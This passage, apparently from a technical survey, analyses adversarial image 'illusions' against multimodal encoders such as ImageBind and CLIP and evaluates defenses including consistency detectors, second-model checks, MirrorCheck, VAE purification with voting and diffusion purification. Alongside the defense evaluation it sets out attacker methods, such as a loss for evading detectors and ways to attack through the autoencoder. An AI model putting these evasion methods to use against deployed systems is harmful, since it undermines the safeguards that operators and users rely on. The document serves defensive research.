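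For AudioCLIP, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.80. JPEG-resistant illusions average 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the detector still catches about 86% of them. The claim that these illusions defeat the detector therefore fits ImageBind much better than AudioCLIP.

The 44% is a rough figure. The standard deviations that Zhang and colleagues report for the averages are close to the mean of the deviations for the six separate alterations. The true deviation of an average can't be larger than that mean, and it is smaller if images that react strongly to blurring don't also react strongly to the other alterations. If the true deviations were half as large, the threshold would rise to 0.83 and catch about 84% of JPEG-resistant illusions on ImageBind. But a cosine can't exceed 1, so clean scores probably have a longer tail on the low side than a normal distribution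 does, which would lower the threshold and let more illusions through.

Averaging all six alterations may not be the best choice either. With JPEG as the only alteration, the calculation gives a threshold of 0.81 on ImageBind and catches about 85% of the JPEG-resistant illusions. JPEG can expose these illusions even though they survive it, because an illusion survives as long as the compressed image is closer to the target text than to any other label. An alignment of 0.40 is enough for that, which leaves most of the embedding free to change, and compression does change it. On AudioCLIP, a horizontal flip alone would catch nearly all of them. Each of these is the best of six results on the same 100 photographs, so a new test would probably be less favorable.

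### Attackers who aim at the detector

Zhang and colleagues optimized the JPEG-resistant illusions to match a text after compression. They did not optimize them against the detector, so the catch rates above say little about an attacker who does. Such an attacker would minimize

1 − cos(θ(x + δ), θ(y)) + λ · (1 − S(x + δ))

where λ sets how much weight goes to evading detection. The techniques for adaptive attacks described earlier supply gradients even through JPEG and random alterations. With six alterations, each step costs at least seven passes through the encoder instead of one, which is affordable.

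One way to evade the detector is to make every copy match the target closely. If an image and its altered copy both have an alignment of a with the target, the cosine between them is at least 2a² − 1, because the angle between the two can't exceed the sum of their angles to the target. To guarantee a score above 0.77, a has to be at least 0.94. Ordinary illusions reach 0.96 on ImageBind, but only before alteration, and JPEG-resistant illusions have an alignment of only 0.40 after compression. An attacker could also evade the detector without this guarantee. Since a weak alignment is enough to fool zero-shot classification, an illusion could keep most of the original image's stable embedding and tilt it slightly toward the target.

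The best available test of detector-aware attacks uses a more elaborate detector for CLIP. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare each image with 70 general prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. They summarize the similarities in 43 numbers, including S(x) for three weak alterations, and train a small network to separate clean profiles from adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, at 5% false alarms, the detector caught 74% of PGD attacks using only statistics about the prompt categories. Adding two measures of stability under alteration raised this to 88%, more than any other single addition, and the full set of features raised it to 93%.

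Vashagh and Razavi-Far report most results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, the ROC-AUC was at least 98% on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10 against three kinds of attack that were not designed to evade the detector. It averaged 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10 when the attacks were also optimized against the detector. If clean and adversarial scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with these averages would catch only about 31% and 40% of attacks while flagging 5% of clean images.

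Some detectors need less computation because they use only the position of the input's embedding, without making altered copies. *GeoDetect* (2026) flags images whose embeddings are unusually far from a set of clean reference embeddings, on the theory that attacks push images into regions where natural embeddings are rare. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested four detectors of this type, including ones based on nearest neighbors and local density. Under detector-aware attacks, their average ROC-AUC was between 65% and 75%. Adding prompts and altered copies therefore improved detection, but not to the level reached against attackers unaware of the detector.

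### False alarms and running time

The practical effect of a 5% false-alarm rate depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a site receives a million uploads, ten of which are illusions. The detector would flag about 50,000 clean uploads, and even if it caught all ten attacks, only about one flag in 5,000 would be correct. No human team could usefully review that list, and blocking flagged uploads automatically would reject one clean upload in twenty.

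For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Under the same normal assumption, this requires an ImageBind threshold of about 0.58, which would still catch about 93% of ordinary illusions but fewer than 2% of JPEG-resistant ones. An operator could not be confident in this threshold, because 100 clean photographs provide almost no information about events that happen once in 100,000. To detect hubs, the operator can also count how many queries retrieve each item.

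*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026), a defense for models that describe images in words, avoids much of the problem because a clean image flagged by mistake gets a slower answer, but usually still a correct one. Its first stage is the consistency detector with ten copies, made by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and compressing, and with a threshold set at 5% false alarms. An image that passes gets an ordinary caption. If an image is flagged, the model also captions all ten copies, and a second check compares the captions. If they disagree, a language model merges them into one description.

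Across three captioning models and three attacks, the two detection stages together caught 91% to nearly 100% of adversarial images and passed 93% to 96% of clean ones. When Kadvil and colleagues made 95% of the images clean, precision (the share of flags that were real attacks) fell to about 57%. The 5% attack rate in that test was still 5,000 times higher than in the example of ten in a million.

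A detection threshold set on one collection of images doesn't always work well on another. With a threshold set on MS COCO, VALD still caught nearly all attacks on Flickr8k, another set of captioned photographs, but it flagged more of the clean images. An operator whose users start uploading screenshots or medical scans would have to recalibrate the threshold.

VALD's results also show why the mix of alterations matters. One of the three attacks, M-Attack, uses random crops during optimization. When Kadvil and colleagues used only crops as the defense, captions of M-Attack images were no more accurate than with no defense, while the full mix recovered most of the lost accuracy. They did not test an attack optimized against the whole mix.

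The running time depends mainly on the number of encoder passes, which is K + 1 for K altered copies. With three copies, Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a detector that needs one pass. For a million uploads, the difference is about six and a half hours on a single graphics card. Batching the copies is faster. VALD embeds ten copies in one batch, which adds 0.1 seconds to the 1.8 seconds that captioning already takes. Its full procedure for suspicious images takes 22.9 seconds, including about 18 to caption the copies.

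### Asking a second model

Instead of altering the image, a detector can keep it as it is and change the model. If a perturbation is tuned to one network, a second network should see the real content and disagree. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, built a detector called Multi-Shield on this idea. An ordinary image classifier picks a label j, while CLIP compares the image with a sentence for every class. The system then computes

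R(x) = maxᵢ cos(image, sentence i) − cos(image, sentence j).

If class j also scores highest under CLIP, R is zero and the system returns the label; otherwise, R is positive and the system abstains. In the three-number example from the first section, the dog photograph had a cosine of 0.29 with the dog sentence and 0.03 with the car sentence. If the classifier labelled the photograph "car", R would be 0.26 and the system would abstain.

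Villani and colleagues attacked 22 combinations of classifier and dataset with AutoAttack at 8/255. In the table, an attacked image counts as a success for the defense if the system labels it correctly or abstains. The adaptive attack is meant to make the classifier and CLIP give the same wrong label.

| Classifiers | No defense | Multi-Shield, unaware attack | Multi-Shield, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
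|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 92% | 20% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 52–67% | 88–93% | 55–70% | 2 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 10–27% | 88–89% | 17–33% | 7–8 |
| Caltech-101, ordinary | 0% | 95–98% | 39–71% | 6–7 |
| Food-101, ordinary | 0% | 97–99% | 28–74% | 3 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets, ordinary | 1% | 95–98% | 18–28% | 3–4 |
| STL-10, ordinary | 0% | 98–99% | 17–61% | 1 |

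The adaptive attack removes most of Multi-Shield's benefit for classifiers that already had adversarial training, leaving a gain of one to seven points. Ordinary classifiers appear to gain more, but abstentions don't explain the gain. On Caltech-101, for example, a ResNet-50 with Multi-Shield withstood 71% of adaptive attacks, abstaining on only 4% of the images and labelling 67% correctly. Yet attacks on the ResNet alone succeed almost every time, and attacks on CLIP alone always do. Fooling both at once may be difficult within 8/255, or the attack may have optimized the combined goal poorly. On all four datasets where ordinary ResNets and a vision transformer were both tested, the attack worked best against the transformer. The CLIP encoders that Villani and colleagues name are also vision transformers, so a single perturbation may fool such a pair more easily.

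Illusions optimized against several encoders at once are harder to detect this way. Zhang and colleagues optimized illusions against two OpenCLIP models, and these fooled both models and ImageBind every time, and AudioCLIP 90% of the time. A detector that checked whether ImageBind and AudioCLIP agreed would have missed at least 90% of them, because both encoders matched them to the same wrong text. It would have caught nearly all the illusions optimized against only a vision transformer, which rarely fooled AudioCLIP.

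The 90–100% range overstates how widely such illusions transfer. The attack had optimized against two of the four encoders, and the AudioCLIP model was only partly trained and still close to the CLIP model it came from. Illusions did not transfer to the fully trained AudioCLIP. A second model offers more protection if its training made it very different from the first and if the attacker can't obtain it, since an attacker who has both models can optimize against both.

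The second model also has to be accurate. Since ImageBind labels 67% of clean photographs correctly and AudioCLIP only 27%, the two must disagree on at least 40% of them, far too many to reject. Multi-Shield keeps such rejections low by using strong CLIP models, including one fine-tuned for CIFAR-10. The method also needs a fixed list of meaningful labels, which a search engine or image generator doesn't have.

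### Comparing an image with its caption or a regenerated picture

For systems that produce text, a detector can check the output against the input. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, tested the obvious method, using CLIP to score how well the caption fits the image. It identified only 51% to 62% of images correctly as clean or adversarial, when guessing would get 50%. They attribute this to CLIP's poor handling of word order and relations. A more direct reason to expect failure on illusions is that the attacker has optimized the image to lie close to the false text in embedding space, so a related encoder will also score the two as a match.

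MirrorCheck passes the model's caption of an input image to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, then compares the generated picture with the original, which avoids comparing images with text. It embeds both pictures with one or more image encoders and flags the original if the embeddings are too far apart. If an attack makes the model describe a dog as a fire hydrant, the generator draws a hydrant, which looks nothing like the dog. Against attacks on seven models that caption images or answer questions about them, the basic version was right 66% to 98% of the time. The weakest result was for MiniGPT-4, where the averages for clean and attacked images differed by only about 0.07 to 0.09.

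The comparison fails if the attack also fools the encoders used to compare the two pictures, so Fares and colleagues choose encoders at random from a pool and add a little noise to their weights for each use. They tested this version against an attacker who knew the whole pool, averaged over the randomness, and used a small trained network to carry gradients from the captioning model to the generator. Detection accuracy was above 98% with seven or more encoders. However, the test used only ten pairs of images and targets, and a detector that missed a quarter of all attacks would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The pool in this test also contained only CLIP and OpenCLIP models, and illusions built on two encoders transfer well within that family.

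MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds with fewer generation steps and somewhat lower accuracy. That is too slow to screen every upload to a large site, but it could serve as a second check on images that a faster detector has flagged.

### Why a strong detector would imply a strong classifier

Published detectors have a poor record. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and found that many missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt claims that detection is easy.

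A detector here is a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version of x within ε. From such a detector, Tramèr constructs an ordinary classifier, which cannot reject inputs, that is robust at ε/2. If the detector accepts an input, the new classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

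If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, then x itself lies within the search area and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an accepted image. That image is at most ε/2 from x̂ and therefore at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so the accepted image must have the correct label. The argument resembles the result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The argument also extends to embeddings. If every accepted version of x within ε has an embedding close to that of x, the same search turns a perturbed input into one with nearly the right embedding.

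Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of at least 81% at 20/255, which implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255, where the best known classifier had 59%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account. Certified results, which come with a mathematical guarantee, fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

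The consistency detector fails the same check. It has a 5% false-alarm rate and misses fewer than 1% of attacks at 16/255, and ImageBind mislabels 33% of clean photographs. Tramèr's formula, one minus the sum of these three error rates, gives a robust accuracy of at least 61%. If this held against every attack, it would imply a classifier with 61% accuracy at half that distance, 8/255. The adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in Villani and colleagues' test kept only 10% to 27% at 8/255. It is more likely that better attacks on the detector exist than that averaging six cosines more than doubles the robustness of adversarial training.

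The theorem does not prove that detection is impossible. The search for an accepted image is far too slow to run on real networks, so a good detector would not provide a usable classifier. If slow methods could achieve robustness that fast ones can't, a strong detector might exist without a comparable practical classifier. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power. The proof also requires a measure of distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, which does not satisfy this condition, so the theorem does not apply to patch detectors.

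## Rebuilding the image with a variational autoencoder and taking a vote

A detector can reject an illusion but can't recover the embedding the image should have had. Purification tries to recover it by rebuilding the image before encoding it. Akbarian and colleagues designed a purification defense specifically against illusions. It makes ten slightly different reconstructions of each image with a variational autoencoder, labels each one, and returns the most frequent label. The defense uses ready-made networks and doesn't change the encoder it protects.

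### Why an autoencoder drops small changes

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The first, E, turns an image x into a much shorter list of numbers, the code. The second, D, turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction error

‖x − D(E(x))‖²

as small as possible on average over many images. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the networks learn to keep what usually matters in natural images and to fill in the rest.

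Suppose an autoencoder stores only the average of each pair of neighboring pixels, and gives both pixels that value when decoding. This works well for photographs, where neighbors usually have similar values. A pair with values 100 and 104 is stored as 102 and decoded as 102 and 102. If an attacker raises the first pixel by 16 and lowers the second by 16, the pair becomes 116 and 88. The average is still 102, so the reconstruction is the same as before and the perturbation is removed. But if the attacker raises both pixels by 16, the average rises to 118 and the full perturbation remains in the reconstruction.

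A linear autoencoder that projects n numbers onto k dimensions keeps, on average, k/n of the squared length of a perturbation in a random direction. The autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion replaces each block of 8×8 pixels in three colors (192 numbers) with 4 numbers, so k/n is 1/48. If it were linear, a random perturbation would keep about 14% of its length, the square root of 1/48. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can instead choose a direction that it preserves.

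Akbarian and colleagues list 83.65 million parameters for their variational autoencoder and 859.52 million for a diffusion model they tested as an alternative. These figures match the autoencoder and the denoising network of Stable Diffusion's first version, so the defense very likely uses both, which an attacker can also download.

### Random reconstructions and the vote

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness to the code. For each number in the code, its first network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the code is a random draw:

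z = μ + σξ, where ξ comes from a standard normal distribution.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

‖x − D(z)‖² + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The penalty is lowest when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, so it discourages the network from removing the noise. The decoder therefore has to produce similar images from nearby codes, and a perturbation that shifts a code by much less than σ has little effect on the image. The strength of this protection depends on β. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder used a β of about one millionth, so its built-in noise is slight.

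Akbarian and colleagues draw N reconstructions of an image, embed each one, pass each embedding to the application and collect the resulting labels. They calculate the probability that the attacker wins the vote as

Σₖ C(N, k) · ηᵏ · (1 − η)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of N and η is the probability that the illusion survives one reconstruction. With ten draws and η = 0.2, the attacker wins 0.6% of the time. With η = 0.6, the attacker wins 63% of the time, so voting only helps if the illusion usually fails in a single reconstruction.

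The formula assumes that the draws are independent, but all ten start from the same perturbed image and may fail together. It also counts only majorities, whereas the defense picks the most frequent label. With a thousand possible labels, either the true label or the attacker's target can win with three votes out of ten.

### Results on ImageBind illusions

The tests used the same ImageBind illusions and procedure as the comparison of simple transformations. BindDiffusion generates a picture from each embedding, and a classifier labels the picture. Similarity is again the cosine between an embedding and that of the original image.

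| Defense | Clean images: true label | Illusions: true label | Illusions: target label | Clean images: similarity | Illusions: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 18% | 18% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| VAE, one reconstruction | 43% | 22% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Diffusion model, one reconstruction | 39% | 25% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| VAE, ten reconstructions | 46% | 43% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
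| Diffusion model, ten reconstructions | 45% | 34% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.81 |

A single reconstruction is enough to keep the attacker's target from becoming the top label, but recovering the true label is harder. The ordinary autoencoder does equally well on clean and attacked images, which suggests that it removes the perturbation, but it loses so much detail that only 18% of the generated pictures are correct. The VAE preserves clean images much better. When the classifier is applied directly to the VAE's reconstructions of clean images, without ImageBind or BindDiffusion, it labels 84% correctly, compared with 85% of the originals.

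With one reconstruction, the VAE recovers 22% of the true labels, slightly fewer than JPEG compression (25%). Its advantage over simple transformations therefore comes from the vote, which raises the figure to 43%. If each of ten reconstructions independently had a 22% chance of producing the true label, that label would receive more than half the votes only about 1% of the time. It would receive at least two votes 68% of the time, which would be enough to win if no wrong label received more than one. The reported 43% lies between these two figures, as expected if the wrong labels are scattered but sometimes repeat.

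Much of the variation between draws may come from BindDiffusion. Diffusion generators start from random noise, so the same embedding can produce a good picture on one run and a poor one on the next. Voting over ten generated pictures corrects for this even if the ten reconstructions are nearly identical. The vote doesn't improve the embeddings, whose similarity to the original stays at 0.82. Voting also helps with clean images, which have no perturbation to remove. When Akbarian and colleagues generated text descriptions instead of pictures, additional reconstructions made no significant difference.

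The headline comparison is between 43% for attacked images with ten votes and 42% for undefended clean images, but the clean images had only one generated picture each. The like-for-like figure for clean images is 46%. Measuring what the VAE adds would require generating ten pictures from each undefended clean image and each JPEG-compressed illusion, and taking a vote there too. With about 100 images, each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points. The rise from 22% to 43% is too large to be chance, but the differences between 42%, 43% and 46% could easily be.

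### What the similarity figures measure

The similarity scores must compare images with images, although Akbarian and colleagues describe the rise from 0.11 to 0.82 in their introduction as an improvement in similarity with the correct text labels. Untouched images have a similarity of exactly 1, while in ImageBind, photographs have an average alignment of only 0.29 with their correct labels. The supplement compares the embedding of each clean image with that of its reconstruction, and its figures of 0.93 for the VAE and 0.92 for the diffusion model match those in the main results.

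The similarity with the attacker's target does appear to be measured between images and text. It falls from 0.72 for undefended illusions to 0.12 after the VAE, close to the 0.09 between a clean image and a random target. Akbarian and colleagues did not test zero-shot classification with ImageBind, but the illusions would probably fail there as well, since illusions with a remaining alignment of 0.17 succeeded only 5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' JPEG test.

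The supplement also suggests that the VAE could serve as a detector. Akbarian and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.93 (standard deviation 0.02) between the embeddings of a clean image and its reconstruction, but only 0.15 (standard deviation 0.05) for an illusion and its reconstruction. The average over the six simple alterations in the previous section was 0.88 for clean images and 0.37 for illusions, with much wider spreads. A system could therefore keep the original embedding when it is similar to the reconstruction's, and use the reconstruction's only when it is not. However, these illusions were not adapted to the VAE, and the detector would need its own adaptive test.

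### An attacker who has the autoencoder

In their related-work section, Akbarian and colleagues describe the setting as black-box, meaning that the attacker can't optimize through the purifier. All the results so far come from such attacks, but Akbarian and colleagues also ran one experiment in which the attacker has the VAE and optimizes through it.

Without a defense, their attacks first steered the image generator at an average alignment of 0.52 (standard deviation 0.12). They set the threshold for success at 0.8, higher than about 98% of these values, and allowed each attack up to 3,000 steps. Attacks generally passed 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps without the VAE, but none passed it with the VAE, and most of those ended below 0.19.

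A threshold of 0.8 is too strict, because an attack that reached 0.6 would count as a failure even though it would usually steer the generator. Zero-shot classification is even easier to fool, since an alignment of about 0.26 can be enough. But the threshold alone doesn't explain the result. If the successful undefended attacks follow a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of them would have succeeded at an alignment of 0.19 or below. The attacks through the VAE barely increased the alignment, since a clean image and a random target already have a cosine of about 0.09.

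Either the VAE blocks nearly everything the attacker can do, or the optimization worked badly. The comparison with JPEG suggests the second. Despite JPEG's rounding, the JPEG-resistant illusions reached an alignment of 0.40 in 200 steps. A VAE has no rounding step, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through it. It would be surprising if the VAE were so much harder to get past, even with fifteen times as many steps.

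Akbarian and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the VAE "disrupting" the gradient flow, which is a typical description of gradient masking. Their account of the test doesn't mention averaging gradients over random draws or replacing weak gradients with an approximation, though both techniques were standard by then. *FlowPure* (2025) tested several purifiers against attackers with full access and found none of them practical in that setting. It suggests that random noise can disrupt precise gradients and that this may be why its deterministic versions did worse.

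*Keep It Real* shows how misleading a failed attack of this kind can be. One of the compressors it tested, Hyperprior, is based on a VAE. With Hyperprior in front of a ResNet-50, accuracy was 79% both on clean images and under an attack of 8/255 that used gradients computed through the compressor. An attack made without knowledge of the compressor lowered accuracy to 27%, and one that used gradients from a small network trained to imitate Hyperprior lowered it to 0.02%. Replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random noise made the original attack no less effective, so the real gradients had carried no useful information. Unlike a plain VAE, Hyperprior rounds its code, so Akbarian and colleagues' defense may not fail in the same way, but their test can't rule that out.

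*Keep It Real* also gives some reason to think a good VAE offers real protection. Compressors trained to produce realistic images were more robust than those trained only to stay close to the original pixels, perhaps because they replace lost detail with plausible new detail that hides the perturbation. With CRDR, a compressor with adjustable realism, the classifier kept 19% accuracy at the high setting and 8% at the low one under a 400-step attack at 4/255. But the protection shrank quickly with larger perturbations and longer attacks. At 16/255, the bound used in the illusion benchmark, accuracy at the high setting was 14% after 10 steps and 1.3% after 400. These attacks succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label. Matching one particular text is harder, so a VAE should do somewhat better against illusions than these numbers suggest.

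A more convincing test of the defense would start with the simplest substitute gradient, which treats the VAE as if it changed nothing, and average it over several random draws. The approximation is reasonable because reconstructions of clean images have a similarity of 0.93 with the originals. The test would not need a gradient for the vote, because an image whose reconstructions nearly all match the target will win it.

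Removing the perturbation bound would help check the optimizer. An attacker without a bound could submit a real photograph of the target, which has an alignment of about 0.29 with its label and passes through the VAE almost unchanged. If an unbounded attack through the VAE still ended with an alignment below 0.19, the optimizer would be the problem.

The same example suggests that the attacker should aim for the embedding of a real photograph of the target instead of the embedding of its label. Alignments of 0.8 with a text are far outside the range of natural photographs, and the VAE is designed to return images to that range. An attack aimed at a photograph's embedding could succeed with an alignment of only 0.29, because BindDiffusion generates recognizable pictures from the embeddings of ordinary photographs.

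### Perturbations that fit inside the code

Rebuilding images to remove perturbations is an older technique than shared embedding spaces. Meng and Chen's 2017 defense, MagNet, used autoencoders to detect suspicious images and to rebuild them before classification. Akbarian and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable to adaptive white-box attacks.

Defense-GAN (2018) used a generative adversarial network, whose generator G learns to turn random codes into realistic images. For each input, it searched for the code z that made G(z) most similar to the input, then classified G(z) instead. Zhang and colleagues consider its value uncertain because it was evaluated mainly on MNIST, a collection of tiny handwritten digits, and they doubt that it would work on other kinds of input. It was the defense that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially in their 2018 study. They found images that the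 generator could produce and that looked like the original digit, but that the classifier got wrong. Even a perfect reconstruction would leave such an image unchanged.

No published attack appears to target Akbarian and colleagues' defense directly. The nearest is a method by Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, which searches for perturbations inside Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, very likely the same network the defense uses. The attacker encodes a clean image as z₀ and then changes the code z to minimize

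−average of L(f(t(D(z))), y) + λ · average of max(0, |D(z) − x| − ε)

where f is a classifier the attacker has access to, y is the true label, L is the classifier's loss and t is a random resizing and cropping. The first term pushes the classifier toward a wrong answer. The second penalizes pixels that change by more than ε, although it doesn't forbid such changes. The attack takes 150 steps and smooths the change to the code every ten steps.

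In the two-pixel example, this corresponds to raising both pixels together. The decoder produces smooth changes spread over neighboring pixels, which the autoencoder can represent and so will probably preserve. At a nominal bound of 16/255, attacks built on a ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer 71% of the time, compared with 50% for the best earlier method. Against defenses that purify the input, they improved on earlier attacks by up to 34 points.

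These attacks only had to cause misclassification, and Shaar and colleagues did not test them against a VAE that rebuilds the input. But the method needs little change to produce illusions. An attacker would replace the classifier's loss with one minus the cosine similarity between ImageBind's embedding of D(z) and the target embedding. Because the autoencoder is public, this could work even for an attacker who doesn't know which defense a system uses.

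### The running time of ten reconstructions

Akbarian and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds for the VAE and 18.3 seconds for the rest of the pipeline, which includes ImageBind, BindDiffusion and the classifier, so the VAE adds less than 2% to the running time. The ratio is similar for arithmetic operations, at 3.57 trillion for the VAE and 155.6 trillion for the pipeline, or 2.3%.

The figures for the diffusion model are less consistent. It took 0.11 seconds on average, about a third of the VAE's time, but according to the supplement by Akbarian and colleagues it needs 33.9 trillion operations, more than nine times as many as the VAE. The standard deviation of its running time was 0.18 seconds, larger than the mean, so a few slow runs may have distorted the measurement. The operation count is more reliable, and it puts the overhead at 22%.

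Neither percentage includes all the computation needed for the vote. Each of the ten reconstructions needs its own embedding, generated picture and label, so the whole pipeline runs ten times. One after another, these runs would take about 186 seconds instead of 18. Processing them together would take less time, but would still require about 1,590 trillion operations in total. If an operator wants only one generated picture, the other nine go unused.

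The VAE also adds a lot of time when a system only computes embeddings. Its 0.3 seconds per image is almost 90 times the 3.4 milliseconds given earlier for embedding an image with CLIP, though the ratio would vary on different hardware. For a million images, the VAE would take roughly 83 hours on one graphics card, compared with about one hour for the embeddings. If the 0.3 seconds covers a single reconstruction, ten would take about 35 days. Rebuilding only the images flagged by a faster detector would avoid most of this time, but would leave in place any illusion that the detector misses.

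### Getting one embedding from ten reconstructions

The vote needs labels, but a search engine doesn't produce any when it adds an image to its index. It stores one embedding to compare with later queries. The defense as tested therefore can't protect an index directly, and Akbarian and colleagues did not test it against hubs.

The operator could store the embedding of a single reconstruction, but would then lose the benefit of the vote. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this benefit for a random diffusion purifier in front of an AI agent that answers questions about text in photographs. On clean images, purification lowered the average accuracy of individual answers by 10.8 points. When the agent instead gave the most common answer from 20 reconstructions, accuracy fell by 4.0 points. For some images, the answers differed between reconstructions,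 and the vote corrected many of the errors.

Another option is to scale the ten embeddings to length 1 and store their mean. How much this helps depends on whether the reconstructions share the same error. Suppose each embedding has a cosine of 0.82 with the original, as in the results above. Its error, the part at right angles to the original, then has a length of √(1 − 0.82²) ≈ 0.57. If the ten errors point in unrelated directions, averaging shrinks them by a factor of √10 to 0.18, and the mean has a cosine of

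0.82 / √(0.82² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.98

with the original. If all ten errors are the same, the mean stays at 0.82. Reconstructions of one image from the same VAE, with only slight noise in the code, probably share most of their error, so the gain may be small.

The operator could also store all ten embeddings and count how many of them match a query. This comes closest to the original vote, but it makes the index ten times larger. It also gives a hub ten chances to appear in the results unless the search engine requires several matches.

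## Diffusion purification, from DiffPure to DiffCAP

A variational autoencoder removes a perturbation by leaving it out of the compressed version of the image. Diffusion purification covers the perturbation, along with the rest of the image, in random noise, then reconstructs the picture with a diffusion model, the type of generative model behind many image generators. In the basic version, the defender needs no examples of attacks. Akbarian and colleagues tried a diffusion model in place of their autoencoder, but most research on the method concerns image classifiers and models that describe images in words.

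### One noise level, worked through

Write x for an image with pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1. The noised image is

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

where the noise is a separate draw from a standard normal distribution for every pixel value, and ᾱ runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). During training, a network receives many noised images and learns to predict the noise in each. If its prediction is n̂, the estimate of the original is

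x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ) · n̂) / √ᾱ

A single jump of this kind gives a blurry result, so most purifiers remove the noise in several smaller steps.

If ᾱ = 0.85, then √ᾱ is 0.92 and √(1 − ᾱ) is 0.39. When an attacker raises a pixel of 0.20 by the full 16/255, the change is 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the pixel becomes 0.325. After scaling by √ᾱ, the pixel contributes 0.30 to the noised image, of which about 0.12 is the perturbation. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.39, more than three times the size of the scaled perturbation.

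Adding noise doesn't remove the perturbation by itself. If the random draw for this pixel is 1, the noised value is 0.69. If the network then predicts the noise correctly, the formula returns 0.325, the attacker's value. To return 0.20, the network has to predict 1.30, including the perturbation in its noise estimate. It tends to do this when the perturbation looks more like noise than like part of a natural image.

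Whether diffusion purification removes a perturbation depends on the perturbation's shape as well as its size. Averaging over n pixels shrinks independent noise by a factor of √n, so the noise averaged over a 10×10 patch has a standard deviation of only 0.039. If the attacker has raised the whole patch by 0.12, the shift stands out by three standard deviations, and the network will probably keep it as part of the picture. If the changes alternate from pixel to pixel, they cancel over the patch and the network can discard them. Likewise, a faint shadow in the true image survives, but fine print of the same contrast disappears, and the network fills the gap with something plausible. Adding more noise removes larger and smoother perturbations, but also larger pieces of the true image.

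A purifier's noise level is usually given as a diffusion time t between 0 and 1. On the standard schedule, ᾱ = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²), which gives these values for settings that appear below.

| Diffusion time t | ᾱ | Noise deviation | 16/255 perturbation after scaling | Noise ÷ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 0.075 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 3.3 |
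| 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 27 |

### The original case for DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean images. This is weak support for the method, because noise that destroys both kinds of image also makes them alike. They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. This limit is the sum of the perturbation's length and two terms that grow with the noise. At ᾱ = 0.85, one of those terms is already at least 4.7 times as long as a full 16/255 perturbation. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that purification brings an image any closer to the original, and the case for DiffPure rests on experiments.

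In those experiments, DiffPure appeared more robust than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255 and t = 0.1, a classifier behind DiffPure kept 71% accuracy, compared with 65% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255 and t = 0.15, three classifiers behind DiffPure kept 41% to 44%, again more than their adversarially trained counterparts.

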